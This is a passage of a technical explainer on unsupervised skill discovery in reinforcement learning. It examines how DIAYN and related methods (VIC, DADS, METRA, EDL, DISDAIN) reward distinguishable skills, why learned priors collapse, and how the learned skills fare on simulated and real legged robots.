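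With a perfect discriminator, though, a skill's average reward can't be negative, because it equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of states that skill visits and the distribution of states all the skills visit together. In the example, the averages are 0.45 nats for skill 1 and 0.60 for skill 2. With an undertrained discriminator the average can be negative, so early in training some skills may still gain by ending their episodes.

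The constant also favours long episodes. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) describes the same effect in imitation learning, where an agent earns reward for behaving like an expert. If the reward is never negative, the agent can keep collecting it without finishing the task, and if it's never positive, the agent has no incentive to survive. Eysenbach and colleagues accept that the constant doesn't suit every environment and suggest removing it in mountain car, where a car should reach the top of a hill as fast as possible. In hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the episode ends when the robot falls, so each extra step upright can earn up to 3.91 nats. The robot therefore has an incentive to balance even without a task reward. This incentive grows with the number of skills, and with ten skills the constant is only 2.30 nats.

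The large negative rewards come from the logarithm. Between the second and third rows of the table, the discriminator's probability falls by less than two percentage points, but the reward falls by three nats. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning*, study how the errors of a discriminator that has only begun to learn carry over into such rewards. In a related task, recognising digits from a few small glimpses, they replaced the learning discriminator with one from a finished run. The policy then learned faster, so the errors do slow learning.

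Their remedy is a reward that is linear in the discriminator's probability and cut off at zero, so it is never negative. They tested it in a four-room grid world, with a discriminator that tells skills apart by their final states. It did as well as a more complex method by Strouse and colleagues that needs several discriminators. But using final states is closer to VIC than to DIAYN, and a linear reward no longer estimates mutual information in nats.

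### Scoring every state

DIAYN gives a reward for every state, so an episode can contain 1,000 rewards instead of the single one in VIC's explicit algorithm. This makes it easier to work out which actions led to higher rewards.

The change also affects which skills count as different. Two routes to the same doorway, which VIC treats as one option, can be two skills in DIAYN. But DIAYN's discriminator receives one state at a time, so it can't use the order of states. If the state includes only the agent's position, the discriminator can't distinguish walking clockwise round a square from walking anticlockwise. It can tell them apart if the state also includes velocity, as it does for the simulated robots.

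Skills can share some states under this scheme, because reinforcement learning maximizes the total reward over the episode. Eysenbach and colleagues tested this with an agent that starts in a narrow hallway leading to a large room. All skills look alike in the hallway, so the reward there is close to zero. The skills still learned to leave the hallway and spread out in the room, where the discriminator could tell them apart.

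### Fixing the prior

VIC can learn its prior, which in the earlier example with three options stopped a duplicate from taking up more than its share. Eysenbach and colleagues found that a learned prior leaves most skills with too little training. A skill that is easy to recognise is sampled more often, so it gets more training and becomes even easier to recognise. They call this the Matthew effect, the sociologist Robert Merton's name for how credit in science goes to those who already have it.

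They learned the prior with a formula. Let ℓ(z) be the average of log q(z|s) over the states that skill z visits. For the current skills and discriminator, the best prior maximizes

Σ p(z) [ℓ(z) − log p(z)]

under the condition that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative to zero with a Lagrange multiplier gives p(z) proportional to exp(ℓ(z)).

This can concentrate practice quickly. Suppose there are 50 skills, and the discriminator gives five of them probability 0.9 in every state they visit and each of the other 45 only 0.02. The formula then draws each of the five with probability 1/6 and each of the others with probability 1/270. After a single update, the effective number of skills, calculated by exponentiating H[Z], has fallen from 50 to about 11. Each weak skill now runs once in 270 episodes instead of once in 50, so it improves more slowly. The discriminator also trains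 on that skill's label less often and assigns it a lower probability, which further reduces how often the skill is drawn.

Eysenbach and colleagues trained 50 skills on three standard tasks: half-cheetah (a two-legged robot that runs in a vertical plane), inverted pendulum (a pole balanced on a cart) and mountain car. When they learned the prior over skills, the effective number of skills dropped to around five.

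"Diversity Is All You Need" labels the learned-prior version VIC, but that version is DIAYN with a p(z) that can change. It still scored every state, for example. The experiment therefore compares two priors within DIAYN, rather than DIAYN with VIC. It also isn't evidence against VIC itself, because VIC allows a fixed prior too, and Gregor and colleagues used one in their own test.

This measure counts only how many skills the algorithm samples, so the uniform prior always scores 50. The experiment shows that the algorithm can stop practising most skills when the prior is learned, but it doesn't show how many distinguishable skills each version ends up with.

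An imitation test comes closer to measuring the skills themselves. Eysenbach and colleagues used trajectories from a DIAYN run with a different random seed as the expert's behaviour. The discriminator picked the skill most likely to have produced each trajectory, and they measured how far that skill's behaviour was from the expert's. Over 600 tasks, the full method matched the expert most closely. A version with a lower entropy weight did slightly worse, and a version with a learned prior did poorly. The experts came from DIAYN itself, which may have favoured the full method. None of the versions scored only the final state, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of scoring every state.

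Some concentration comes from the objective itself rather than from a failure of training. In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) analyse the ideal case in which an algorithm can give any probability to any policy. The distribution that maximizes mutual information gives no probability to almost all policies. It includes only those whose state distributions are furthest from the average and, under a mild condition, at most as many distinct policies as there are states. In one environment with three states, it includes only two. But this limit hardly matters for a robot with continuous joint angles, so it doesn't explain why half-cheetah ends up with a handful of skills. The more likely cause is the feedback between a skill's prior probability and how much it is practised.

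### Choosing which skills to practise

A uniform prior avoids the collapse, but the agent then spends as much time on skills it has mastered as on those it is still learning. In *Diversity Progress for Goal Selection in Discriminability-Motivated RL*, Lintunen, Ady and Guckelsberger (2024) looked for a learned prior that doesn't collapse. They first repeated the comparison with 20 skills and five random seeds in a simple navigation task, half-cheetah, and ant (a four-legged robot). The prior learned with VIC's method collapsed again.

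They blame REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method that VIC uses to update its prior, and call the case against learned priors "overgeneralised". Their own results seem to support the charge of overgeneralisation, but REINFORCE can't be the whole explanation. Eysenbach and colleagues describe a closed-form update for their learned prior, and that prior collapsed too. The underlying problem seems to be that both methods give more practice to skills that are already recognisable.

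Lintunen and colleagues give more practice to skills that improve the discriminator. At every step, the discriminator's error for the running skill is 1 − q(z|s), and its error for each other skill is the probability it wrongly assigns to that skill. The algorithm compares the recent average of these errors with the average some hundreds of steps earlier. The drop, averaged over all the skills, is the "diversity progress" of the skill that was running, and skills with more progress are more likely to be chosen. Once a skill is easy to recognise, its errors stop falling and the algorithm practises other skills more.

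With this method, the effective number of skills didn't collapse. A temperature setting controls how strongly the prior favours the skills that are progressing most. In half-cheetah, the 20 skills were easier to tell apart after 100 rounds of training than with a uniform prior, although the uniform version caught up later. This is early evidence, as Lintunen and colleagues judged the separation by eye from a two-dimensional projection of the trajectories and say they lack a good measure of diversity.

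Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Skill Discovery via Regret-Aware Optimization*, apply a similar idea to skills described by continuous vectors. A second policy proposes skills to practise, and it earns a reward for those whose estimated value has risen most since the last stage of training:

V_k(s₀|z) − V_{k−1}(s₀|z)

Here V_k(s₀|z) is the return the agent expects from skill z at stage k, starting from s₀. Zhang and colleagues call the difference regret. Regret usually means the gap between the current policy and the best possible one, but that gap is unknown here, so they use recent improvement as a sign that there is more to learn. The algorithm also keeps several earlier versions of the proposing policy, because the agent forgot old skills when it kept only one.

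Zhang and colleagues built their method on METRA, a later method that replaces the discriminator with a learned measure of how many steps apart two states are. In a large maze, an ant robot using their method reached 51 percent of test goals without further training, compared with 45 percent for METRA. In a similar maze with a simple point in place of the robot, their method reached 81 percent and METRA 78 percent. They also changed how the method represents states and skills, so the choice of skills may not account for the whole gain.

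On a plane without walls, their ant covered less ground than METRA's. They explain that every direction is equally promising there, so uniform sampling works best, and that their agent also had a wider range of skills to learn. A uniform prior therefore seems a sensible default when skills are about equally hard to learn, but wasteful when some take much longer than others.

### The optimum on a grid

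Eysenbach and colleagues work out which skills DIAYN should learn on an N × N grid where the agent can move up, down, left or right. An agent that tries to leave the grid stays where it is. They assume very long episodes, so that the cells a skill visits early don't matter. According to the paper's main text, the "unique optimum" is to divide the cells evenly between the skills, with each skill visiting its own share uniformly.

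In the proof, one of two skills covers the top half of the grid and the other covers the bottom half. Every cell then identifies the skill, so H[Z|S] is zero. H[Z] is ln 2, the maximum for two skills. With an entropy weight of zero, the objective contains only these two terms, so the even split maximizes it.

This proves that the split is an optimum, but not that it's the only one. A left–right split does equally well, as noted in the proof. More importantly, the skills don't need to cover the grid. If skill 1 goes to the top-left corner and keeps pushing against the wall, and skill 2 does the same at the bottom right, each cell they occupy still identifies the skill, so the objective is again ln 2. On an 8 × 8 grid, these skills use only two cells but score the same as a pair that divides all 64 between them.

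The analysis by Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine suggests that mutual information alone can even favour concentrated skills when their number isn't fixed in advance. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are the shares of time the policy spends in each state. The achievable points form a solid with flat faces, and the skills that maximize mutual information lie at its corners. A skill that spreads evenly over half a grid is a mixture of narrower behaviours, such as shuttling between two neighbouring cells, so it lies away from the corners.

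With a positive weight, the entropy term makes the solution that roams over half the grid score higher than the one that stays in a corner. An agent in a corner can choose between two moves that keep it there, which gives an entropy of ln 2. An agent that roams over half the grid can choose freely among four moves in most cells and has to rule one out only next to the border with the other skill.

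The policy that Eysenbach and colleagues draw for these border cells needs a small repair. It stays in place with probability 1/4, but away from the outer wall no action does that. Moving sideways with probability 3/8 in each direction and back inwards with probability 1/4 still visits every cell equally often. With this correction, the scores on an 8 × 8 grid are:

| What the two skills do | I(S;Z) | Action entropy | Score at weight 0 | Score at weight 0.1 | Score at weight 1 |
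|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in opposite corners | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 1.39 |
| Visit one half each, uniformly | 0.69 | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 2.00 |
| Visit one half each, all allowed moves equally likely | 0.69 | 1.33 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 2.02 |
| Both wander over the whole grid | 0 | 1.39 | 0 | 0.14 | 1.39 |

The third row shows that the even split is slightly below the optimum when entropy counts toward the score. If the agent chooses equally among the three moves that don't cross the border, it visits border cells only three quarters as often as the others and scores slightly higher. In their proof, Eysenbach and colleagues show only that the even split falls short of the optimum by at most ln 4/(2N), which is 0.09 nats on this grid and shrinks as the grid grows.

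On the grid, any incentive to cover more cells comes from the entropy term, and it is small at the weight used in the experiments. A skill that roams over half the grid scores about 0.06 nats higher than one that stays in a corner, whereas being recognisable adds 0.69 nats.

The advantage also depends on the environment, since it arises only when sitting still restricts the agent's choice of actions. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* gives an example without this restriction. An agent has three actions at the start. One reveals a hidden fact about the world, and each of the other two leads to its own state, which the agent can never leave. Two skills can each enter a different one of these states and then act at random forever. The state identifies the skill and the actions have the highest possible entropy, so the skills maximize the DIAYN objective at any positive entropy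 weight, but the agent never learns the hidden fact. The example is artificial, but it rules out any general guarantee that the entropy term makes skills explore.

### How random a skill should be

The entropy term also influences where the border between two skills' territories falls. Skills lose some freedom of action along their shared border, so the objective favours short borders. For example, two skills can divide a grid of 4 by 10 cells into two blocks of 4 by 5, with 8 cells along the border, or into two strips of 2 by 10, with 20. The blocks score higher. By the same reasoning, if two rooms are joined by a doorway, each room should become one skill's territory, with the border in the doorway. At an entropy weight of 0.1, however, the blocks score only about 0.01 nats higher than the strips, so this preference could easily be lost in the noise of training.

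If the weight is too high, the objective rewards randomness more than recognisability. In the table above, two skills that both wander over the whole grid have the highest action entropy but are indistinguishable. They score higher than the skills in the third row once the weight passes about 12. This threshold is specific to the grid, where a wrong step does little harm and episodes are very long.

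Eysenbach and colleagues tested different entropy weights with a point that moves around a two-dimensional box by choosing its direction and speed. With a low weight, the skills travelled far in different directions but left large parts of the box unvisited. With a higher weight, they visited a more varied set of states, and with a still higher one they became hard to tell apart. In the robot experiments, they found that a weight of 0.1 gave the most stable learning. With 20 half-cheetah skills at this weight, the entropy of the actions soon levelled off while the discriminator kept improving at recognising the skills, so the skills grew more distinct without becoming deterministic.

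## The skills DIAYN learned in locomotion benchmarks

Eysenbach and colleagues ran their main experiments on three simulated robots commonly used to compare reinforcement learning algorithms. Half cheetah looks like a cheetah seen from the side, with one front leg, one back leg and six motorised joints. It moves in a vertical plane, so it can run forwards or backwards and tip over, but it can't turn. Hopper is a single leg with three motorised joints and also moves in a vertical plane. Ant has a round body, four legs and eight motorised joints, and it can walk in any direction. Of the 111 numbers in the ant's state, 84 are contact forces. The state leaves out the ant's position on the ground, so the discriminator has to tell skills apart by posture and movement.

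Each robot's benchmark reward increases with forward speed and subtracts a penalty for strong motor commands. Of the three robots, hopper and ant also get one point for every step they stay up. The DIAYN agents never received these rewards in training. Eysenbach and colleagues calculated them afterwards to see how each skill would have scored.

### The skills and their scores

Half cheetah learned to run in both directions at various speeds, do flips and fall over. Hopper learned to balance, hop forwards and backwards, and dive. Ant learned to jump, flip onto its back, rotate in place and walk along many curves. The last column of the table gives the scores that Eysenbach and colleagues quote for standard algorithms trained directly on the benchmark reward.

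| Robot | Behaviour | Benchmark score | Agents trained on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half cheetah | Running forwards | Far above −100 | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Half cheetah | Running in place, backflips, flopping on its nose | About −100 | |
| Half cheetah | Running fast backwards | Far below −100 | |
| Hopper | Hopping or standing for the whole episode | At least 1,000 | 1,000 to 3,000 |
| Hopper | Hopping hard forwards or diving backwards | 100 to 1,000 | |
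| Hopper | Falling over at once | Below 100 | |
| Ant | All learned skills | None above 1,000 | 700 to 2,000 |

Eysenbach and colleagues take the wide range of scores as evidence that the skills are diverse. This is reasonable for half cheetah, where the score mostly tracks speed and direction. But different skills can earn similar scores. For example, a backflip and running in place both earn about −100.

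"Diversity Is All You Need" reports that one of the skills DIAYN learns often solves the benchmark task. The evidence is strongest for half cheetah, which has no bonus for staying up, so a skill can only score well by running forwards. The task also suits the method because a robot in a plane can run in only two directions. Skills that differ in velocity are therefore likely to include fast forward running.

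The claim is weaker for hopper. A hopper that stands still for all 1,000 steps of an episode collects about 1,000 points from the survival bonus alone, which is already the bottom of the range for agents trained on the reward. The constant −log p(z) term in DIAYN's own reward also favours staying up, so the two rewards partly coincide. Some of the skills that reached 1,000 did hop, but the score alone isn't enough to identify them.

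The claim fails for ant. None of the learned skills makes the ant walk in a straight line, and they score no better on the benchmark than an untrained ant that does nothing, which gets close to 1,000. The quoted range is a poor basis for comparison here, since a motionless ant also beats the weakest agents trained on the reward. The skills probably fail because straight ahead is only one of very many directions open to a robot that can turn, and nothing in DIAYN's objective favours a straight path over a curve.

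Even when a skill solves the task, finding it requires running every skill, measuring the benchmark reward and keeping the best. With 50 skills, one full episode of each takes 50,000 steps. This is quick in a simulator, but the selection uses the reward.

The same choice affects a comparison with VIME, which gives one policy a bonus for exploring. Eysenbach and colleagues scored both methods on forward distance, height and distance from the start, and some DIAYN skills did well on each measure while VIME did poorly. A set of skills has more chances than a single policy to do well on a measure chosen afterwards. That is an advantage of learning many skills, but it doesn't mean that a typical DIAYN skill explores better than VIME.

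### Finetuning the best skill

Eysenbach and colleagues tested three uses for the skills. In the first, they took the highest-scoring skill for each robot and trained it further on the benchmark reward. The comparison agent had the same network architecture but started from random weights. Over five random seeds, the pretrained agent learned faster on all three robots.

In *Diversity Is All You Need*, copying the critic as well as the policy sped up learning further. This could have done harm, because the critic had learned to predict DIAYN's reward rather than the benchmark's, but the two rewards were close for the best skill.

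The ant result is the most informative. The ant's best skill was no better than standing still, but finetuning still helped, so a skill can be a useful starting point even if it doesn't solve the task. The pretrained networks may already contain ways of coordinating the legs that an agent trained from scratch would take a long time to find.

The plots leave out the steps spent on pretraining. Eysenbach and colleagues justify this by assuming that only the reward is hard to obtain, or that many later tasks use the same pretraining. The experiment therefore shows that DIAYN can reduce the number of steps for which someone has to supply a reward, but not that it reduces total practice, which is what matters on a physical robot that wears out.

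### Letting a controller choose the skills

The second use is hierarchical control. A high-level controller receives the same state as the skills, picks a skill, runs it for a fixed number of steps and then picks again. Training on the new task updates only the controller.

A simple test used a point moving in a box with 25 evenly spaced goals. The reward rose with the number of skills, and the controller needed to choose a skill only once per goal because one of the skills already ended up nearby.

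The harder tests used the robots:

| | Half cheetah with hurdles | Ant with waypoints |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Jump over boxes 25 cm high, placed every 3 m | Visit five corners of a 4 m square in order |
| Reward | For bounding up and over the hurdles | 1 point for each waypoint, within 0.5 m |
| Steps per skill | 10 | 100 |
| Choices in 1,000 steps | 100 | 10 |

The ant starts in the middle of the square and returns to its first corner at the end, a route of about 19 metres. The controller makes ten choices, or about two for each of the five waypoints. Exploring ten choices of skill is much easier than exploring 1,000 choices of eight motor commands. But the controller can't correct a skill for 100 steps, so each skill has to take the ant somewhere useful on its own.

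DIAYN learned both tasks better than VIME and two standard algorithms, TRPO and soft actor-critic. Restricting the discriminator to the ant's centre of mass improved the ant's result further. But none of the competing algorithms had a hierarchy or any reward-free practice, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage came from these particular skills and how much from making fewer decisions. A controller choosing among skills learned in some other way would have been a more demanding comparison.

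Switching skills mid-episode also creates a mismatch with training, because DIAYN holds each skill for a whole training episode. In *Divide, Discover, Deploy*, Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated four-legged robot with one skill per episode and found that it tended to keep its first behaviour even after they changed the skill. They suspect that the policy learns to infer the skill from the robot's own state and then ignores z. Drawing new skills several times per training episode fixed the problem. The cheetah and ant controllers evidently worked without this change, but it is easy to make and should benefit a hierarchy.

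### Imitating a demonstration

The third use needs no new training at all. Given a demonstration in the form of a sequence of states, Eysenbach and colleagues pick the skill

ẑ = argmax over z of Π_t q(z|s_t)

The discriminator gives each skill a probability at every state of the demonstration, and the method picks the skill whose probabilities have the largest product. If skill A gets 0.5 at each of three states, its product is 0.125. Skill B, with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, gets only about 0.008. A skill that rarely visits some part of the demonstration therefore scores much lower, even if it fits the rest very well.

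The method doesn't need the expert's actions, and it returns a policy that can react to disturbances, which a replay of recorded actions can't. But it ignores the order of the states, so shuffling the frames of a demonstration wouldn't change the policy it returns. It can also only produce behaviours already among the skills. On half cheetah, it imitated standing upright, flipping and landing on its face, but not a handstand.

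The 600 imitation tasks mentioned earlier, in which the expert trajectories came from DIAYN with another random seed, used simpler control problems instead of the three robots. An agent with only five skills imitated worse than one with 50. The discriminator's rating of the chosen skill predicted how closely the imitation would match, so a user could reject a poor match before running it. It is less clear whether this would work for human demonstrations, which may contain states unlike any in the discriminator's training data. A classifier can assign high confidence to such states without good reason.

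### Later measurements on the same robots

The most serious doubts about the ant skills come from Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*. Their method, DADS, replaces the discriminator with a network that predicts the next state s′ from the current state and the skill. The reward is

r = log q(s′|s,z) − log [average of q(s′|s,z_i) over skills z_i drawn from the prior]

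The DADS reward is high when the active skill makes the next state predictable and other skills would probably have led to a different state. DADS therefore approximates the forward form of mutual information instead of the reverse form.

Sharma and colleagues ran each ant skill repeatedly and measured how much the ant's position varied between runs, relative to how far it travelled. They restricted the input of DIAYN's discriminator to the ant's position, because DIAYN needed this restriction to learn competitive navigation skills. Even so, the same DIAYN skill took the ant to widely different places, while the DADS skills followed much more consistent paths.

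Skills can vary in this way and still score perfectly on DIAYN's objective. Suppose 20 skills divide the ground around the ant into equal sectors of 18 degrees. At a distance of 15 metres, each sector is almost five metres wide. The discriminator can identify a skill with certainty wherever it ends up in its sector, and the entropy bonus encourages this variation.

This imprecision hurts a controller that has to chain several skills together. In a navigation test, a high-level controller failed to reach goals with DIAYN's skills, but the same kind of controller succeeded with those from DADS. Sharma and colleagues were testing DADS, their own method, against a rival, though they thank Eysenbach, among others, for help in reproducing the baselines. Their result doesn't directly contradict the waypoint experiment, because the goals in the navigation test could be 15 metres away along each axis,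 while DIAYN's waypoints were at most four metres apart.

DIAYN's objective also doesn't reward rhythm, which matters for nearly every way of walking or running. In *Periodic Skill Discovery*, Park, Cho and colleagues (2025) criticise mutual-information methods for this and argue that these methods often find simple or static skills. In their method, the skill is a number L, and the behaviour should repeat every 2L steps. A network maps the robot's states onto a circle of diameter L, with states L steps apart on opposite sides. The agent gets the most reward when each step moves its mapped state around the circle by a chord of length L sin(π/2L). For L = 10, the chord is 1.56 units long, and 20 steps complete a cycle.

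A special reward for rhythm produced gaits with a wide range of periods on robots including half cheetah, hopper and ant. The skills worked well in a hurdling task, where it helps a controller to be able to lengthen or shorten its stride before a jump. But rhythm can emerge without such a reward, as in some of the DIAYN skills that balanced a pendulum by swinging back and forth with different periods.

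### From simulation to four-legged robots

In *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Ahn and colleagues (2020) used a version of DADS to train D'Kitty, a small four-legged robot with 12 motors, to walk without a task reward. They changed DADS to reuse old experience, which made it up to four times more efficient in simulation. Training on the real robot took about 300,000 steps and 20 hours over three days.

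During the first hour, the robot mainly learned to stay upright, because a fall ended the episode. After five or six hours, it had a regular gait but moved in fairly random directions. By about 16 hours, it could walk reliably in several directions, using two different gaits. With randomly chosen skills, it then travelled an average of 2.17 metres in ten seconds and fell once in 20 trials. A planner could combine the skills to get the robot to a goal without further training.

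The experiment used no reward, but people had to put the robot back in position, tighten its screws and sometimes replace motors. Cameras tracked the robot's location, and Sharma and colleagues restricted the prediction network to that location so that the skills would involve travel. As the robot improved, it ran out of room, so they had to shorten the episodes from 200 steps to 60, which eventually hurt learning.

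More recent projects mostly train in simulation and transfer the result to the physical robot. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* directly tests DIAYN's discriminator with 100 skills on a simulated Unitree A1, a commercial four-legged robot. To measure coverage, the paper divides the range of each of the robot's velocities, rotation speeds and tilt measurements into 50 intervals, then averages the share of intervals that the skills visited.

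| What the discriminator sees | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Velocity and rotation speed | 42.9% |
| Velocity, rotation speed and tilt | 49.6% |
| All of these plus joint angles and joint speeds | 22.2% |
| The same information split among three discriminators | 58.7% |

The reward rose fastest with the full observation, but most of the resulting skills held the robot still in different poses. The coverage measure leaves out joint angles, so it doesn't count variety in posture, which seems right for locomotion. Penalties for collisions, jerky actions and bouncing helped the final skills work on a real A1.

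Cathomen and colleagues found a similar weakness on ANYmal-D, a larger four-legged robot. They measured how much the skills differed in position and turning speed. DIAYN scored 0.39 for position and 1.07 for turning speed, while METRA, the distance-based method, scored 9.83 and 0.21. They explain that DIAYN does better on quantities with a limited range, such as turning speed, whereas a robot's distance from its starting point can keep growing.

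Cathomen and colleagues therefore used METRA for position and DIAYN for turning, then trained a controller to reach goals up to 15 metres away on rough ground. With skills from DIAYN alone, the robot reached 3.4 percent of the goals. It never collided but ran out of time in the other trials. With the mixed skills, it reached 79.7 percent, close to the 87.1 percent of a hand-tuned walking controller, although results varied a lot between runs. They then ran skills from their framework on the real robot, and an operator could combine commands such as walking and pitching.

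Some of this success came from human guidance. Cathomen and colleagues chose which parts of the state each method should diversify, penalised excessive joint forces and added a reward for standing in a stable posture, which the policy could weight more or less heavily. The posture reward cut thigh contacts from about 4 percent of steps to 0.03 percent and also made the skills easier to tell apart, so such guidance doesn't necessarily reduce diversity.

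Two other projects on the A1 combine diversity with an explicit task. In one of them, *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion*, Rho, Garg and colleagues (2025) add a diversity reward to a simple reward for moving forwards. The algorithm adjusts the weight of the diversity reward according to whether it helps with the task. The simulated robot learned to leap a 48 cm gap, climb a 25 cm platform and crawl under a 29 cm opening, and a real A1 performed the leap. The robot learned none of these skills from the diversity reward alone, and METRA worked better than DIAYN as the source of that reward.

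The skills also became more alike as training went on. Early in training, 43 percent of randomly chosen skills could clear the gap, and later 97 percent could. Rho and colleagues welcome this because it removes the need to search for the right skill. But it also means the method uses diversity to find one solution and doesn't preserve a varied set of skills.

In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues, 2025), an A1 robot learned a range of forward gaits from five hours of real-world practice, guided by a reward for forward speed and a hand-written definition of safe states. After damage to a leg, the robot tried different gaits and kept the best. This method did better than the competing methods in three of five real damage scenarios, though with only two runs of each. Some gaits were similar and relied on the same legs, which made them more vulnerable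 to damage to those legs.

Another approach is to choose the behaviour only after a reward is given. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Armengol Urpí et al., 2026) trains a policy with a latent variable z, as DIAYN does, but z encodes a reward function. The algorithm learns features B(s) of each state, and for a new reward r it sets z to the average of B(s)r(s) over stored experience. The policy can then pursue that reward without further training.

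When Hu and colleagues chose z at random during practice, the simulated robot learned a narrow set of movements and dragged its feet. Adding a term that favoured natural movement stopped the dragging but made the robot explore even less, probably because standing still satisfied the term. They solved this by having the robot practise behaviours that led to rarely visited states, and the resulting policies worked on a real four-legged robot without recordings of animals or people. *BFM-Zero* (2025) applied the same family of methods to a real humanoid, but Hu and colleagues point out that it relied on motion-capture data.

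Reward-free methods still lag behind ordinary reinforcement learning on legged robots. According to *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026), reinforcement learning already makes four-legged robots walk reliably over varied ground, and the hard problems are now understanding scenes and handling objects. Cathomen and colleagues tried both kinds of problem in simulation. When they rewarded diversity in the position of a 10 kg box, the robot seldom learned to walk up to the box first, and when it did push the box, it often rammed it. The robot explored among scattered obstacles but never learned to avoid them.

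## Coverage: why the discriminator discourages exploration

A discriminator can recognise a robot standing in fifty different poses as easily as one walking in fifty directions, so a set of perfectly recognisable skills may leave most of the environment unvisited. Gregor and colleagues noticed that VIC tended to refine skills for places it could already reach. Two later papers isolated the problem in small mazes. Campos and colleagues trace it to the reward, which is lower in new states than in familiar ones even if the discriminator has learned everything it can, whereas Strouse and colleagues trace it to the discriminator's lack of data from unvisited places. The two explanations lead to different remedies.

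### What a new state is worth

Campos and colleagues consider N equally likely skills and a discriminator that has learned perfectly from the agent's experience so far. Its output for skill z in state s is then ρ(z|s), the share of past visits to s that happened under z, and the reward is

r = log ρ(z|s) + log N

If only skill z has ever visited s, the share is 1 and the reward is log N, the highest possible. If no skill has visited s, the share is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Campos and colleagues assume that a discriminator with no evidence falls back on the prior and gives every skill 1/N. The reward is then

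r = log(1/N) + log N = 0

With ten skills, the agent can earn 2.30 nats per step in a familiar state and nothing in a new one.

The forward form of mutual information, which DADS uses, doesn't help. Its reward can be written as

r = log [ρ(s|z) / Σ ρ(s|zᵢ)] + log N

where ρ(s|z) is how often skill z visits s and the sum runs over all N skills. In a state that only z visits, the fraction is 1 and the reward is log N. In a new state every term is zero, so Campos and colleagues add a tiny number ε to each. The fraction becomes ε/(Nε), or 1/N, and the reward is zero again.

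This calculation describes the first visit. If the agent returns to the state under the same skill, the discriminator learns to associate the two and the reward climbs towards log N. A familiar state also yields log N only when a single skill visits it. When k skills share a state equally, each earns log(N/k), which gives some incentive to spread out. But ten skills can easily occupy ten separate spots in one room, and then no skill could earn more anywhere else.

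### Mazes where the skills stay at home

Campos and colleagues tested this in two-dimensional mazes with continuous positions. The agent sees its own coordinates but not the walls, moves up to 0.95 units along each axis per step, and has 50 steps per episode. They trained ten skills with DIAYN, without the entropy term in its objective, and ten with a model-free version of DADS. Both learners still received a small bonus for random actions, so the missing entropy term probably matters little here.

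The hardest maze measures 10 by 10 units and has narrow passages between its rooms. Most skills from both methods stayed in the starting room and went to different parts of it. Campos and colleagues ran the untrained policy network 100 times with each label and plotted where it went. Training divided this region among the skills without enlarging it, and each skill repeated something the untrained policy already did.

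If the skills come from the random policy's behaviour, they should depend on where that policy starts. They did in a test with two 12-unit corridors that differed only in the starting point. The agent learned completely different skills when it started in the middle than when it started near the left end, although it could reach the same places in both corridors.

### Explore, discover, learn

The remedy that Campos and colleagues propose, called Explore, Discover and Learn (EDL), separates three jobs that VIC and DIAYN do at once.

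1. **Explore.** The algorithm collects a sample of states that the skills should cover, ideally spread evenly over the whole environment.
2. **Discover.** A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and reconstructs it, sorts the sample into ten groups. Each group's code becomes a skill.
3. **Learn.** A policy learns to reach the states that belong to each code, with the reward log q(s|z), where q is the autoencoder's decoder.

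Campos and colleagues model q(s|z) as a Gaussian, so for a fixed width the third reward is, apart from a constant,

r = −‖s − g_z‖² / 2σ²

where g_z is the centre of group z and σ is the width. The agent earns more the closer it gets to g_z. This reward doesn't change as the policy learns, and it can be high in places the policy has never been, because the sample of states came from somewhere else.

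In a 5 by 5 maze, the two earlier methods never reached the right-hand side, while EDL's skills spread over the whole maze. For EDL's first stage, Campos and colleagues used State Marginal Matching (SMM), which rewards a policy for visiting states that are rare under a learned density model. EDL also learned nearly the same skills from both starting points in the corridor. In a tree-shaped maze, restricting the sampled states to the right-hand side kept all ten skills there. A user of DIAYN can choose which features the discriminator receives, but can't easily make it favor one side of a maze.

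SMM failed to explore the maze with narrow passages, so Campos and colleagues used an oracle, a program that supplies positions from all over the maze. With these positions, EDL learned skills that covered the rooms. The experiment shows that the second and third stages work if exploration has already succeeded, but the oracle removed the original difficulty of finding the far rooms.

In the third stage, the Gaussian reward measures straight-line distance, so an agent on the wrong side of a wall can be close to its goal and lose reward by going around the wall. Campos and colleagues needed an additional technique, Sibling Rivalry, to get policies out of these local optima.

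### Overlap and missing data

Strouse and colleagues observe that a discriminator's predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. Several skills may really end in the same place, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty. More data won't reduce it, so the policy has to change. The discriminator may also have been trained on too few visits to a place to predict which skill leads there. This is epistemic uncertainty, and it disappears with more visits. The ordinary reward is low in both cases, so when the uncertainty is epistemic, it discourages the agent from collecting the data that would raise the reward. Strouse and colleagues call this pessimistic exploration.

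Their remedy is a bonus for the second kind of uncertainty only. Let O be the part of the trajectory that the discriminator sees, and let Φ stand for the discriminator's parameters, treated as unknown. The bonus is the information that learning the correct label would give about those parameters:

I(Z;Φ|O) = H(Z|O) − H(Z|O,Φ)

The first term is the total uncertainty about the skill. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the right parameters were known, which comes from overlap. Subtracting the second term from the first leaves the uncertainty due to missing data.

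Nobody can calculate this exactly for a neural network, so Strouse and colleagues train K discriminators from different random starting weights and treat them as K guesses at the right parameters. The bonus becomes

r_bonus = H[average of the K predictions] − average of the K entropies

Averaging cannot reduce entropy, so the bonus is never negative, and it is zero when all the discriminators agree. Strouse and colleagues call the bonus DISDAIN, short for discriminator disagreement intrinsic reward.

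The table shows this calculation for two skills and two discriminators. The ordinary reward uses the discriminators' average prediction, as in their algorithm, and is calculated for the case where skill 1 is running.

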